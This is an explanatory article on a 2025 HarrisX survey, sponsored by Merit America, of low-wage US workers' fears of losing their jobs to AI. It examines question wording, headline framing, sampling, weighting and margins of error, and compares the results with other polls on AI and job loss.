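# Low-wage US workers and the fear of losing jobs to AI: what the HarrisX and Merit America survey shows

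## What the survey asked and what it found

In autumn 2025, the polling firm HarrisX asked low-wage US workers about artificial intelligence, their finances, education and their chances of getting ahead. Merit America, a nonprofit that trains low-wage workers for better-paid careers, commissioned the survey. Of the workers surveyed, 49% thought they were likely to lose their job because of AI, and 70% said that if they had the power, they would stop companies from developing AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs.

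The survey ran online between October 28 and November 11, 2025. HarrisX defined low-wage workers as adults with a bachelor's degree or less who had a job or were looking for one and who earned under $50,000 a year. It based the national results on a sample of 1,000 of them. Merit America (2025) presented the questions and answers in a slide report dated December 2025, and HarrisX's *Findings from a Nationwide Survey of Low-Wage Workers* (2025), a six-page memo, covered the same material more briefly. HarrisX (2026) made the findings public in a press release on January 16, 2026. Axios published *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* the same day and labeled it an exclusive.

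Pollsters ask a small sample of a large group the same question, then use the answers to estimate how the whole group would have answered at that time. If 49% of low-wage workers expect to lose their jobs to AI, that figure measures their expectations, and the share who actually lose their jobs to AI may be lower or higher.

### Who paid for it and who ran it

Merit America started in 2018. According to its *About Us* page, it combines courses from outside providers, such as Google's career certificates on Coursera, with career coaching and help in finding work. More than 20,000 people have gone through its programs. Learners pay nothing until at least three months after they finish or leave, and can defer payment for up to five years while they earn less than about $40,000 a year. Fortune put the top price of a program at $8,400 in 2023. Donors and employers, including Google.org, the Walmart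 Foundation and Schmidt Futures, cover much of the remaining cost. The organization is fairly large for its kind, with revenue of $43.2 million in 2023, according to tax filings summarized in ProPublica's *Merit America* entry.

Merit America, the survey's sponsor, sells at a subsidized price what the survey found workers wanted. This isn't a reason to dismiss the results, since sponsors pay for many polls and Merit America published the wording of its questions, so anyone can check its claims against them. But a sponsor has a say in which subjects a survey covers and which findings go at the top of the press release, so those are the first places to look for its influence.

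HarrisX, part of the Stagwell group, does research for large companies, public institutions and nonprofits. It advertises that The Washington Post named it the most accurate pollster of the 2020 presidential election. An election record is some evidence that a firm can find the right people and count them properly. It is much weaker evidence about a survey like this one, because there is no election result to check the answers against and they depend heavily on how the firm worded each question.

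### The answers on AI

The table gives the main AI questions, slightly shortened, with the national results.

| What HarrisX asked | What low-wage workers answered |
|---|---|
| How do you feel about AI? | 48% positive, 52% negative |
| Will AI make it easier or harder for low-income Americans to improve their finances through hard work? | 53% harder, 32% easier, 15% don't know |
| How likely is it that you will need to change careers in the future because of AI? | 56% likely, 44% unlikely |
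| How likely is it that you will lose your job in the future because of AI? | 49% likely (17% at the strong end), 51% unlikely (21% at the strong end) |
| How prepared is the U.S. government to address AI's opportunities and challenges? | 56% not prepared, 44% prepared |
| Knowing that AI may require people to keep learning new skills, how concerned are you about keeping up in your field? | 73% concerned, 27% not concerned |
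| If you had the power, would you stop AI companies from developing technology that could eliminate a lot of jobs? | 70% yes, 30% no |
| Do the Silicon Valley leaders behind AI advances care about its impact on ordinary Americans? | 64% disagree, 36% agree |

Most of these percentages combine stronger and milder answers. On job loss, 17% of workers chose the strongest "likely" answer and 32% chose a milder one, which HarrisX added to get 49%. Only the question about low-income Americans' finances has a "don't know" share. On the other questions the two sides add up to 100%, so a worker who leans slightly one way counts as much in the headline figure as one who is certain.

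The wording of the skills question may have raised the 73% figure. HarrisX first told respondents that AI at work might mean people would have to learn new skills constantly, then asked how concerned they were, "Knowing that." This gave them a reason for concern just before they answered. Some would have worried anyway, but nobody can tell how many because HarrisX did not ask a comparison group the question without the lead-in.

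Men, workers under 45 and people of color were more likely than others to feel positive about AI. The workers as a whole were gloomy about more than AI. About 70% felt their household was not on track to achieve the American Dream, 64% thought the economy was doing worse than a year earlier, and 46% expected it to decline further. Only 36% thought the economy worked well for people like them, while 85% thought it worked well for the wealthy.

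Workers who felt negative about AI were also less hopeful about the economy. Only 18% of them expected it to improve in the next year, compared with 31% of those who felt positive about AI. In the memo, HarrisX took this to mean that workers' feelings about AI shape their broader economic outlook, but a single poll can't establish that. Workers whose hours have just been cut may become more negative about both the economy and AI, and the percentages would look the same. In the press release, HarrisX made the safer claim that the attitudes are correlated.

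### From the questionnaire to the headline

The slides, the memo, the press release and the news story give nearly the same figures but describe them in quite different terms, sometimes more alarming and sometimes less.

HarrisX asked workers how likely they thought they were to lose their job in the future because of AI, and 49% said it was likely. Above the chart of the answers, Merit America wrote that almost half think AI "will force them to lose their job". HarrisX wrote in its memo that about half think they "could lose" it. Within a month, the same answers had been described in both stronger and weaker terms than "likely".

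The share of workers who expect to lose their job to AI could vary widely with the wording of the question. In the survey, 17% of workers answered with a strong "likely", 32% with a mild "likely", 30% with a mild "unlikely" and 21% with a strong "unlikely". People who call an event somewhat unlikely will usually grant that it could happen. If the 30% would grant that, then 79% of workers think they *could* lose their job to AI. If only those who answered with a strong "likely" would say that AI *will* take their job, the figure drops to 17%. Both figures are guesses, since HarrisX didn't test either wording. But a blunter question does seem to get a lower number. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative with the pollster Ipsos, found that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 believed AI would replace their jobs altogether.

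In its press release, HarrisX accurately reported a near-even split between the 49% who called job loss likely and the 51% who called it unlikely. A few paragraphs earlier, Rebecca Taber Staehelin, Merit America's co-chief executive, spoke of "tremendous fear" about AI across the nation, but none of the survey's job questions was about fear. A student with a summer job at a call center may expect software to replace her and not much mind, while a father of three may lie awake over a risk he considers unlikely. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup on worry itself, finding that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete.

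Axios wrote in its headline that "most" lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs, but reported further down that 49% think they could lose their jobs to AI, which is just under half. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the survey can't establish whether the true share is just above or just below half.

A more generous reading of the headline's "most" relies on another figure Axios reported, that 56% think they may have to change jobs because of AI. But HarrisX had asked about changing *careers*. A cashier who moves to another store's checkout has changed jobs but not careers, while retraining as a nursing aide would be a career change, and could happen without a layoff. An editor could fairly argue that anyone who expects AI to push them into a new career sees a threat to their current job. But that is the editor's inference, and a reader who sees "most"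 above a story about job loss will assume that most workers expect to lose their jobs.

Neither HarrisX nor Merit America seems to have objected to the headline of Gold (2026). HarrisX posted a condensed version of the story on its website under the same title, and Merit America includes the story, with its headline, on its *In the press* page. The HarrisX version contains three results: the 52% who feel negative about AI, the 56% who think the government is unprepared, and the 70% who would stop AI that eliminates jobs. None of these results concerns the respondent's own job, which is the subject of the headline.

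It helps to read the question before the headline, which takes about a minute with this survey because the slides show the wording next to nearly every chart. The main things to check are the verb ("will", "could", "worry"), whom the question is about, and which answers people could choose from.

HarrisX asked, "How do you feel about AI?" and 52% answered negatively. In its press release, HarrisX described them as "unsure or fearful" about AI's impact on their future. Axios described them as fearful or unclear about how AI could affect their jobs, which turned a general question about AI into a finding about employment. HarrisX had also asked for one word to describe people's feelings about AI, and "unsure" or "fearful" may well have come from those replies, but the 52% figure did not. HarrisX also reported in the press release that workers' attitudes to AI made almost no difference to whether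 they expected it to disrupt their own careers. On that evidence, the 52% figure can't be used to measure how many workers are anxious about their jobs.

HarrisX asked workers how likely they would be to take part in training and coursework if it were free, and 86% said they would. The question did not specify a subject, but the press release called it "free AI training". When HarrisX asked the same workers which types of training would help them most, only 18% picked digital or AI skills, while on-the-job training came first with 46%. Axios more accurately wrote "free training". Two months later, Merit America (2026) announced a new program track called AI Essentials, which may explain the press release's wording.

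The survey gives weaker support for a claim near the top of the press release, that demand was soaring for job training and "not future guaranteed income or government programs". In the closest question, HarrisX asked people to choose between two government responses to job losses from AI. Investing in new job training programs was preferred by 67%, and creating new social support programs for the unemployed by 33%, but both are government programs. HarrisX never asked people to choose between training and a guaranteed income. It asked whether they would still look for meaningful work if they had a guaranteed income, and 77% said yes. It also asked how they would feel about a society that met everyone's basic needs but in which hard work had no effect on success, and 57% felt positive about it. That last result is hard to square with the press release, and HarrisX left it out of both the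 release and the text of the memo.

There are smaller errors elsewhere. The question about government preparedness covered only the US government, but HarrisX added "economic institutions" in its memo. The 70% figure comes from a question about AI that could eliminate "a lot of jobs". Merit America (2025) shortened this to AI that could eliminate jobs in a fact sheet on Boston, and in the press release's passage on Boston it became AI that "would take away jobs". The difference matters because a worker could easily favor stopping a technology that might eliminate a great many jobs but oppose stopping one that will eliminate some.

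### Change over time, and causes

The word "soars" in that press release is also a claim about change over time, and Merit America's leaders later made others. In *2028 candidates will face a new kind of economic anger*, Connor Diemand-Yauman (2026), Merit America's other co-chief executive, cited the survey as showing that lower-wage voters see AI "in increasingly dire terms". He may be right about the trend, but this survey can't show it, because HarrisX questioned these workers only once. To measure a change, a pollster has to put the same question to a similar sample at least twice. The research website Our World in Data points out that this is rare in polling on AI. Gallup does repeat its question, so Saad could report that the share of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete had risen by seven points in a year.

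Merit America has also used the survey to assess its own work. It advertises that 70% of its learners feel positive about AI, compared with 48% of "workers nationally", although the 48% describes low-wage workers only. Its *2025 Impact Report* presents the learners' greater optimism as a sign of what access to the right support can do. That may be true, but these learners chose to enroll in an online career program, often a technical one, and people who dislike technology are less likely to do so. To separate the program's effect from the kind of person it attracts, Merit America would need at least to survey the same learners before and after the program, and preferably to follow a similar group who never enrolled.

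## Who counted as a low-wage worker and how they were sampled

HarrisX set its limit for low-wage workers at $50,000 a year. Researchers who study low pay usually use an hourly limit, which covers a different group of people. Someone who earns $24 an hour and works 40 hours a week all year makes $49,920 and qualifies under the survey's definition. So does a dental hygienist who earns $45 an hour but works only 20 hours a week, for $46,800 a year. A security guard who earns $16 an hour and works 62 hours a week across two jobs makes about $51,600 a year and does not qualify.

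A common cutoff for low pay is two-thirds of the median hourly wage. *Who Is the Low-Wage Workforce?* (2023), from the research network WorkRise, used the median for people aged 25 to 54, which put the cutoff at $16.98. More than a quarter of the labor force earned less than that. Oxfam's *The Crisis of Low Wages* (2024) used a flat $17 and counted 39 million workers, or 23%, below it. Two-thirds of the median for all workers was similar in 2025, at $17.11, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*.

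At full-time hours, HarrisX's limit works out to about $24 an hour, close to the 2025 US median wage of $25.67 reported in the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The advocacy group One Fair Wage counted 67 million workers earning less than $25 an hour, nearly half the workforce, in a report covered by Common Dreams' *Nearly Half of US Workers Earn Below a Living Wage*.

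Counting by yearly earnings gives an even larger group. In the Social Security Administration's *Wage Statistics for 2022*, 101.4 million people earned under $50,000, or 59% of everyone who earned a wage that year. That includes people with graduate degrees, whom HarrisX left out, and teenagers with summer jobs. The share has probably fallen since, as pay has risen. The agency's figure for median yearly pay rose from $40,847 in 2022 to $43,223 in 2023. Even so, the survey's "low-wage workers" are probably about half of all US workers, around twice as many as Oxfam counted.

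Most respondents were well below the limit, though, with 68% earning under $35,000, roughly what a full-time worker makes at WorkRise's $16.98 an hour. Some of them may have had a decent hourly rate but few hours, and others had no job. Even those earning just under $50,000 made less than the typical full-time worker, who earned $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

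The high pay limit makes it harder to interpret the finding that 49% expect to lose their job to AI. Bookkeepers and claims clerks earning $23 an hour qualify, and their prospects may be quite different from those of cooks and cleaners. HarrisX didn't break down the job-loss answers by hourly pay or occupation in its slides or memo, so readers can't separate the workers whom Oxfam or WorkRise would call low-wage from the rest.

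### Who answered

Women made up 55% of the respondents. People under 35 made up 43%, and people 55 or older made up 16%. The respondents were 46% white, 25% Hispanic and 21% Black. Nearly half had no more than a high school education, and 11% had a bachelor's degree.

Fewer than half of the respondents (47%) worked full-time. Another 28% worked part-time, 19% were unemployed and looking for work, 3% were stay-at-home parents and 3% were full-time students. The parents and students presumably had some paid work or were looking for it, since the definition required one or the other, but HarrisX did not explain how it classified them.

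The unemployed share of the HarrisX sample, 19%, looks too high. The US unemployment rate was 4.4% in December 2025, as the Economic Policy Institute noted. The share should be higher in this group than in the whole labor force, because almost anyone without a job earns under $50,000. But suppose every unemployed person qualified for the survey, along with half of the people who had jobs. For every 100 people in the labor force, about 4 unemployed people and 48 with jobs would qualify, so the unemployed would be about 8% of the group. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since the official rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, while HarrisX let respondents describe themselves. People without a job may also have more time to fill in surveys.

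Neither the slides nor the memo makes clear whether HarrisX asked people without a job how likely they were to lose one. If it asked only people with jobs, the 49% describes them, but the sample shrinks to about 750. If it asked everyone, the figure for people with jobs could differ a lot from 49%.

The share of people with jobs who expected to lose them to AI could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. Of every 100 respondents, 49 answered "likely" and about 25 had no job (19 unemployed, 3 parents and 3 students, counting all the parents and students as jobless). If none of those 25 answered "likely", all 49 "likely" answers came from the 75 people with jobs, which is 65% of them. If all 25 answered "likely", only 24 of the 75 did, or 32%.

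Both ends of that range are very unlikely, because they would require everyone without a job to have given the same answer. If 60% of people without jobs said "likely", the figure for people with jobs would be 45%, and if 40% did, it would be 52%. So the uncertainty is probably a few points either way, about as large as HarrisX's published margin of error. HarrisX could remove this uncertainty by reporting employed people's answers separately.

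### How 1,000 people became 3,048

HarrisX described its total sample as 3,048 people but gave a margin of error of 3.1 points, which is the margin for 1,000. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ number of respondents)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an even split, where sampling error is largest. The 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in 95 out of 100 random samples. The result is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, with 1,000 respondents, and would be 1.8 points with 3,048.

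HarrisX was right not to claim the smaller margin of error, because most of the extra respondents came from a few places. It first sampled 1,000 low-wage workers from across the country. It then added an oversample, meaning extra respondents recruited so that a place has enough people for its own results. The oversample included at least 200 people in each of five states (Colorado, Florida, Texas, Utah and Washington) and five metro areas (Atlanta, the Bay Area, Boston, Los Angeles and New York City), for a total of 2,048, or about 205 per place.

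HarrisX published a margin of error for each place, which can be used to estimate roughly how many people responded there. For Texas, a margin of 5.8 points implies about 285 people. If 205 of them were added to the base sample, the other 80 were already in it, which is about right for a state with 9% of the US population. All ten places together had roughly 2,320 respondents, or three-quarters of everyone who answered, compared with only about 270 of the 1,000 people in the base sample.

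A simple average of all 3,048 answers would therefore mostly describe those ten places. To prevent this, HarrisX "weighted down" the oversamples, counting each respondent in them as less than one person. Colorado, for example, had about 208 respondents, or 6.8% of the total, but has under 2% of the country's population. Each Coloradan should count about a quarter as much as the average respondent.

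About 730 of the 3,048 respondents lived outside the oversampled places, but they have to represent nearly three-quarters of the country's low-wage workers. The survey's national figures are therefore about as precise as those from 1,300 people spread evenly across the country, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

Even a margin of 3.1 points is slightly too low, because the formula doesn't account for weighting, which usually makes results less precise by counting a few respondents much more than others. Marquette Law School's *U.S. Supreme Court and National Issues Survey, May 20-26, 2026* (2026) had 1,001 respondents, almost exactly as many as HarrisX's base sample, and reported a margin of 3.4 points.

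With either margin of error, the 49% to 51% split on job loss is a statistical tie, and the true share of "likely" answers could be anywhere from 46% to 52%. The 2-point gap between the two answers has a margin of error twice as large, about 6 points, because each person who switches answers changes the gap by two people. If low-wage workers were split evenly, more than a quarter of random samples of 1,000 would still have 49% or fewer answering "likely".

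### Is Boston different?

Merit America used the oversamples to report on particular places and emphasized Boston most. There, 77% of workers would stop AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs, compared with 70% nationally. The table shows responses to that question and two others on AI for all ten places. The numbers of respondents are estimates based on the published margins of error.

| Place | Respondents | Margin of error (points) | Would stop such AI | Feel negative about AI | Say US government is not prepared for AI |
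|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1,000 | 3.1 | 70% | 52% | 56% |
| Colorado | 208 | 6.8 | 72% | 59% | 68% |
| Florida | 267 | 6.0 | 65% | 50% | 57% |
| Texas | 285 | 5.8 | 70% | 47% | 49% |
| Utah | 208 | 6.8 | 68% | 57% | 64% |
| Washington | 220 | 6.6 | 71% | 57% | 69% |
| Atlanta | 220 | 6.6 | 69% | 48% | 55% |
| Bay Area | 220 | 6.6 | 69% | 52% | 55% |
| Boston | 214 | 6.7 | 77% | 57% | 63% |
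| Los Angeles | 234 | 6.4 | 69% | 48% | 54% |
| New York City | 242 | 6.3 | 71% | 47% | 52% |

A comparison between Boston and the country is subject to chance error from both samples. The published margins are calculated for a 50-50 split, so they are slightly too wide for results like 77% and 70%. The exact margins are 5.6 points for Boston and 2.8 for the country. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.3 points. The 7-point gap is just outside that margin, but within the 7.4 points calculated from the published margins.

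Taken alone, the Boston result would be weak evidence of a real difference. But it is the largest of ten gaps, and the largest of ten will often look big by chance. Even if all ten places had the same opinion as the country, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would fall outside its margin of error. Allowing for the ten comparisons, the gap would need to be about 9 points. Workers in Boston may really be keener on stopping AI, but this survey is not good evidence that they are.

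The Boston fact sheet, Merit America's *Findings on AI, Higher Education, Affordability, and Achieving the American Dream* (2025), also gives a "net" score for feelings about AI, which is the positive share minus the negative share. The score was −14 in Boston and −4 nationally. The share who felt negative was only five points higher in Boston (57% against 52%), but the net score counts that difference twice, once as a higher negative share and once as a lower positive share. The five-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. Workers in Utah and Washington were as negative as those in Boston, and workers in Colorado were slightly more negative.

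Some regional differences are large enough to take seriously. In Washington, 69% said the US government was not prepared for AI, 13 points above the national figure and 20 above Texas. Colorado was 12 points above the national figure. In Utah, 46% of workers had taken part in a job training program, compared with 32% nationally. The slides give only the national result for the job-loss question, so readers can't tell whether workers in Boston, or anywhere else, are more worried about their own jobs.

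### Where the respondents came from

All of these margins assume that HarrisX picked people at random, which it probably didn't. The slides and the memo say only that the survey ran "via online panel". Online panels are usually opt-in, made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, normally for a small reward. *Process + methodology*, from another polling firm, Talker Research, explains that such panels find members through social media campaigns, affiliate networks and deals with publishers. Pollsters who pay for a randomly recruited panel tend to say so, as Marquette did when it named its panel and described how members were found.

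In randomly recruited panels, by contrast, the pollster chooses the people. NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes one run by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. NORC draws households at random, follows up with those that don't reply, and accommodates people who have no internet access or dislike going online. An opt-in panel misses those people entirely, which could matter in a survey about technology.

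HarrisX disclosed the dates, sample sizes, weighting traits, margins of error and the wording of most questions, which is more than many sponsored polls disclose. But its slides and memo do not name the panel, explain how the panel recruited its members, or describe any checks for careless or fake answers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, asks for some of this information in *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), which says pollsters should describe the lists, websites or other sources behind a sample they did not draw at random.

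HarrisX weighted the answers by age, gender, race and region to match Census data. Suppose half of low-wage workers are under 40, but only 40% of a survey's respondents are. The pollster would count each younger respondent as 1.25 people and each older one as 0.83. If younger workers are less worried about AI, this removes the error from having too few of them in the sample.

Weighting only corrects for traits the pollster includes, and HarrisX's list includes neither employment nor education. HarrisX uses both in its monthly poll with Harvard, along with income and how likely people are to be online, according to HarrisX's *Our Partners*. Leaving out employment may not have affected the results much. If 60% of the unemployed respondents had answered "likely" on job loss, cutting their share of the sample from 19% to 8% would lower the overall 49% by only about 1.5 points.

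A harder problem is that people who join panels may differ from others of the same age, gender, race and region. For example, weighting treats a 30-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas who fills in surveys for gift cards as a stand-in for another who works double shifts in a kitchen and has never heard of the panel. The panel member may be more at ease with technology, or she may earn part of her living from online tasks that AI now does, and nobody knows whether such differences raise or lower the share of workers who say they fear losing their jobs to AI.

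A Pew Research Center study published in 2023 compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels, each with about 5,000 US adults. One opt-in sample came from a marketplace that pools many panels, one from a single panel and one from a blend of sources. Pew checked the answers against reliable figures, mostly from government, on 28 subjects such as voter turnout and receipt of benefits. After weighting, the random panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples were off by about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults.

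HarrisX's respondents were fairly young and a quarter of them were Hispanic, so its errors could well be larger than Pew's average of 5.8 points. Pew's average suggests that 3.1 points is too small a figure for the total uncertainty in the 49%. But the 49% isn't necessarily off by 5.8 points, because Pew tested facts, and there is no official record of how many people expect to lose their jobs to AI.

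Some of the error comes from people who click through without reading, or who lie to qualify for a reward. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. People who answer like this tend to choose "yes" or the agreeable option, which pushes some results up more than others. Suppose that one in ten of HarrisX's respondents had picked "likely" and "yes" without thinking. Among the rest, the share expecting to lose their job would be 43% instead of 49%, a clear minority rather than a near-tie, while the share who would stop AI would be 67% instead of 70%, still a clear majority.

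AI has made it easier to cheat on surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI program he had built to take surveys passed 99.8% of the checks that pollsters use to catch inattentive or automated respondents. In a sample of 1,000 split 49% to 51%, adding about 20 fake "likely" answers would be enough to reverse the order. There is no sign that this happened to HarrisX, but it published nothing that would let an outsider rule it out. Separately, AAPOR now also wants pollsters to disclose any respondents they generated with AI themselves.

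There is still a good case for an opt-in panel here. It is much cheaper than a random one, and HarrisX got 3,048 responses in 15 days. It also reaches small groups. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so a random panel of 10,000 adults would include around 100 people there, perhaps half of them low-wage workers by HarrisX's definition, far fewer than the 200 HarrisX wanted. Dynata (2026), a large supplier of survey respondents, advertises nearly 70 million. NORC itself combined its random panel with other sources to survey teenagers (*AmeriSpeak Teen Omnibus*, 2025).

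Random panels also lose people. For Pew Research Center's *Harris, Trump Voters Differ Over Election Security, Vote Counts and Hacking Concerns* (2024), 90% of the panel members Pew contacted took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Pew still has to use weighting to make up for these losses. Because it started from a random draw, it knows whom it invited and can estimate who is missing, while an opt-in panel has no list of the people who never saw its advertisement.

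## What the 49 percent figure measures, compared with other polls

Even with a perfect sample, the 49% would depend on the wording of the question. In the ten months after HarrisX's survey, other polls of Americans used different wording, and the share of respondents who expected or feared losing a job to AI or other technology ranged from 6% to 53%.

### How the wording can move the result

HarrisX asked about likelihood, not fear. Gallup has asked about both, so its results give some idea of the difference. In 2023, Gallup found that 14% of workers thought it likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In August of that year, Gallup (2023) found that 22% of employed adults were worried that technology would make their job obsolete in the near future. By 2026, the figures had risen to 18% for likelihood and 27% for worry.

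More people worry about losing a job to technology than think it likely, so HarrisX would probably have got a higher figure if it had asked about worry.

HarrisX also set no time limit beyond "in the future". Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 2% chance each year that AI will take her job. Her chance of losing it within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Over the 35 years until she retires, it is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. With the same beliefs, she could answer "unlikely" to Gallup and "likely" to HarrisX.

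The answers at the other end of the scale fit this explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which half of employees said it was "not at all likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Only 21% of HarrisX's respondents chose the strongest "unlikely" answer. It is easier to rule out losing a job to technology for five years than for a whole working life. But some workers may have read the question more narrowly. A cook who changes employers every year may take "your job" to mean her present one, which she expects to leave long before AI could do it.

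Naming AI as the cause could raise or lower the figure. It excludes people who expect to lose their job for other reasons, such as the store closing or the owner retiring, which should lower the figure. But it also brings up a much-discussed threat that people may not have been thinking about, which could raise it. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 22% worried about technology making their job obsolete and 20% worried about a layoff for any reason. In 2026 the figures were 27% and 24%, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), an account of the poll by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The gaps between the two worries are small enough to be chance. But technology is only one of many causes of layoffs, so worry about layoffs in general should be much more common than worry about technology. That it isn't suggests people don't add up the causes before they answer.

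Workers also had to decide what counts as AI. Gallup's wording, which covers any new technology, would include a supermarket cashier who expects to lose her job to self-checkout machines, but she might answer either way to HarrisX. Other things being equal, Gallup's broader wording should have produced the higher figure.

HarrisX's results for this question contain no "don't know" answers. A fair number of people choose that answer when pollsters offer it. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 13% of workers were not sure how AI would affect their job opportunities. Another 17% had not heard of AI being used at work, so Pew did not ask them. In the HarrisX survey, 15% answered "don't know" to the question about low-income Americans' finances.

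If 15% had done the same on job loss, drawn evenly from both sides, the result would have been 42% likely, 43% unlikely and 15% unsure. If they had all come from the people who chose the milder "likely" answer, the 49% would have fallen to 34%. Many respondents may have had no firm view, since 62% chose one of the two milder answers. Guessing would also explain why workers' feelings about AI had so little to do with whether they expected it to disrupt their careers, but the same pattern would appear if workers had thought carefully about their own jobs and set aside their opinion of the technology.

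### What other pollsters asked

Gallup's 18% comes from one of the largest surveys on the subject, which 23,717 US employees answered in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Gallup drew them from a panel it recruits at random, and the margin of error was 0.9 points. In most of Gallup's surveys since 2023, only 3% to 4% of employees said they were "very likely" to lose their job (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*), whereas 17% of HarrisX's respondents chose the strongest "likely" answer.

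The figure of 27% of workers who worry about obsolescence comes from a much smaller Gallup telephone poll in August 2026. Gallup (2026) reached 1,200 adults, of whom 507 had jobs. With 507 workers, the margin of error for the 27% is about 4 points before accounting for weighting.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked about AI in December 2024 and December 2025 by adding questions to the Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE), the New York Fed's monthly survey of about 1,300 US household heads. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI. In *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) counted a 4 or 5 as concern. About 10% of workers were concerned in 2025, up from 5% a year earlier.

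Ipsos ran its survey for Groundwork Collaborative in June 2026, using a randomly recruited panel. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) lists the five answers from which 1,309 employed people chose:

- AI will replace their job.
- It is unlikely to replace the job but will improve it.
- It won't replace the job but will make some tasks harder.
- It won't replace the job but will make it less satisfying.
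- It won't affect the job.

Only 6% chose the first answer.

Two other surveys used different measures. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20%. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported an Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI.

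| Survey and date | What people answered | Time limit | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarrisX for Merit America, Oct.–Nov. 2025 | How likely they are to lose their job because of AI | None ("in the future") | Workers earning under $50,000, including job seekers | 49% likely |
| Gallup (Kemp), Feb. 2026 | How likely new technology, automation, robots or AI is to eliminate their job | Five years | Employees | 18% likely |
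| Gallup (Saad), Aug. 2026 | Whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete | "Near future" | Employed adults | 27% worried |
| Boston Fed (Bracha and colleagues), Dec. 2025 | Whether they worry about losing their job to AI | None | Working household heads | 10% worried |
| Boston Fed, same survey | Whether they expect AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry | None given | Working household heads | 60% expect it |
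| Ipsos for Groundwork Collaborative, June 2026 | Which of five effects AI will have on their job | None | Employed people aged 18 to 75 | 6% "will replace my job"; 10% of those earning under $50,000 |
| Hartley and colleagues, through March 2026 | The percentage chance of losing their job to generative AI | Two years | Workers who had heard of generative AI | 20% on average |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Whether they worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | None given | US adults | 53% worried |

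The 20% from Hartley and colleagues is the average probability workers gave of losing their job to AI within two years, not the share who expect to lose it. Most workers gave answers well below 20%. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put their chance under 5%. Among those who did, only about 10% put it above 50%, which is the share who thought they were likely to lose their job if "likely" means more likely than not.

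The 53% from Reuters is high partly because it covers whole households, so a respondent who feels safe at work may still say yes because of a partner or a grown child. If two earners live together and each has a 27% chance of being worried about their own job, at least one of them is worried in 47% of such households (1 − 0.73²), assuming their worries are unrelated.

The lack of a time limit may help to produce a high figure, but it isn't enough by itself. The Boston Fed and Ipsos set no limit either, and their figures were among the lowest in the table. The surveys also differ in how they treat people with mixed feelings. A worker with mixed feelings in the Boston Fed survey could choose 3 out of 5, and the economists would not count her as concerned. On HarrisX's question, she had to choose a side.

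### Why one poll found 49% and another found 10%

In the Ipsos survey, 10% of respondents earning under $50,000, the closest match to HarrisX's sample, said AI would replace their job. That is 39 points below HarrisX's 49%, and the two surveys differed in their questions, samples and dates.

The difference in timing can't explain the gap. Ipsos polled people seven months after HarrisX, and other polls had shown worry about AI rising. If both firms had polled in the same month, the gap would probably have been wider.

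The wording could explain most of the gap between the polls. Most of HarrisX's 49% came from the milder "likely" answer, which someone could easily choose if she thought AI would probably take her job but was far from sure. In the Ipsos survey, she would have had to choose between a flat prediction that AI *will* replace her and four answers that say it won't or is unlikely to. Many people would hesitate to make that prediction. If only the 17% who chose HarrisX's strongest "likely" answer would have made it, the gap would shrink from 39 points to 7.

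Ipsos also let people answer that AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling without replacing it. More than one in five workers earning under $50,000 thought so, according to Groundwork Collaborative. Another 10% expected AI to replace them, so over 30% in total thought AI would be bad for them at work. HarrisX's job-loss question had no such answers, so some workers who expected AI only to make their jobs worse may have answered "likely".

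Differences between the samples could account for the remaining 7 points. HarrisX probably used an opt-in panel, and it wouldn't be surprising if a few percent of respondents in such a panel carelessly answered "likely". HarrisX also included people who were looking for work, whereas Ipsos asked this question only of people with jobs. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of unemployed people said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed people.

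Income is harder to compare. HarrisX limited its sample by personal earnings. Groundwork Collaborative refers to workers who "earn" less than $50,000, but Ipsos weighted its sample by household income and may have used household income for this breakdown too. If so, a cashier who earns $30,000 and is married to an electrician who earns $80,000 would be in HarrisX's group but not in Ipsos's. Ipsos's group would then come from poorer households with less to fall back on, and would probably be more fearful, so this difference doesn't help explain Ipsos's lower figure.

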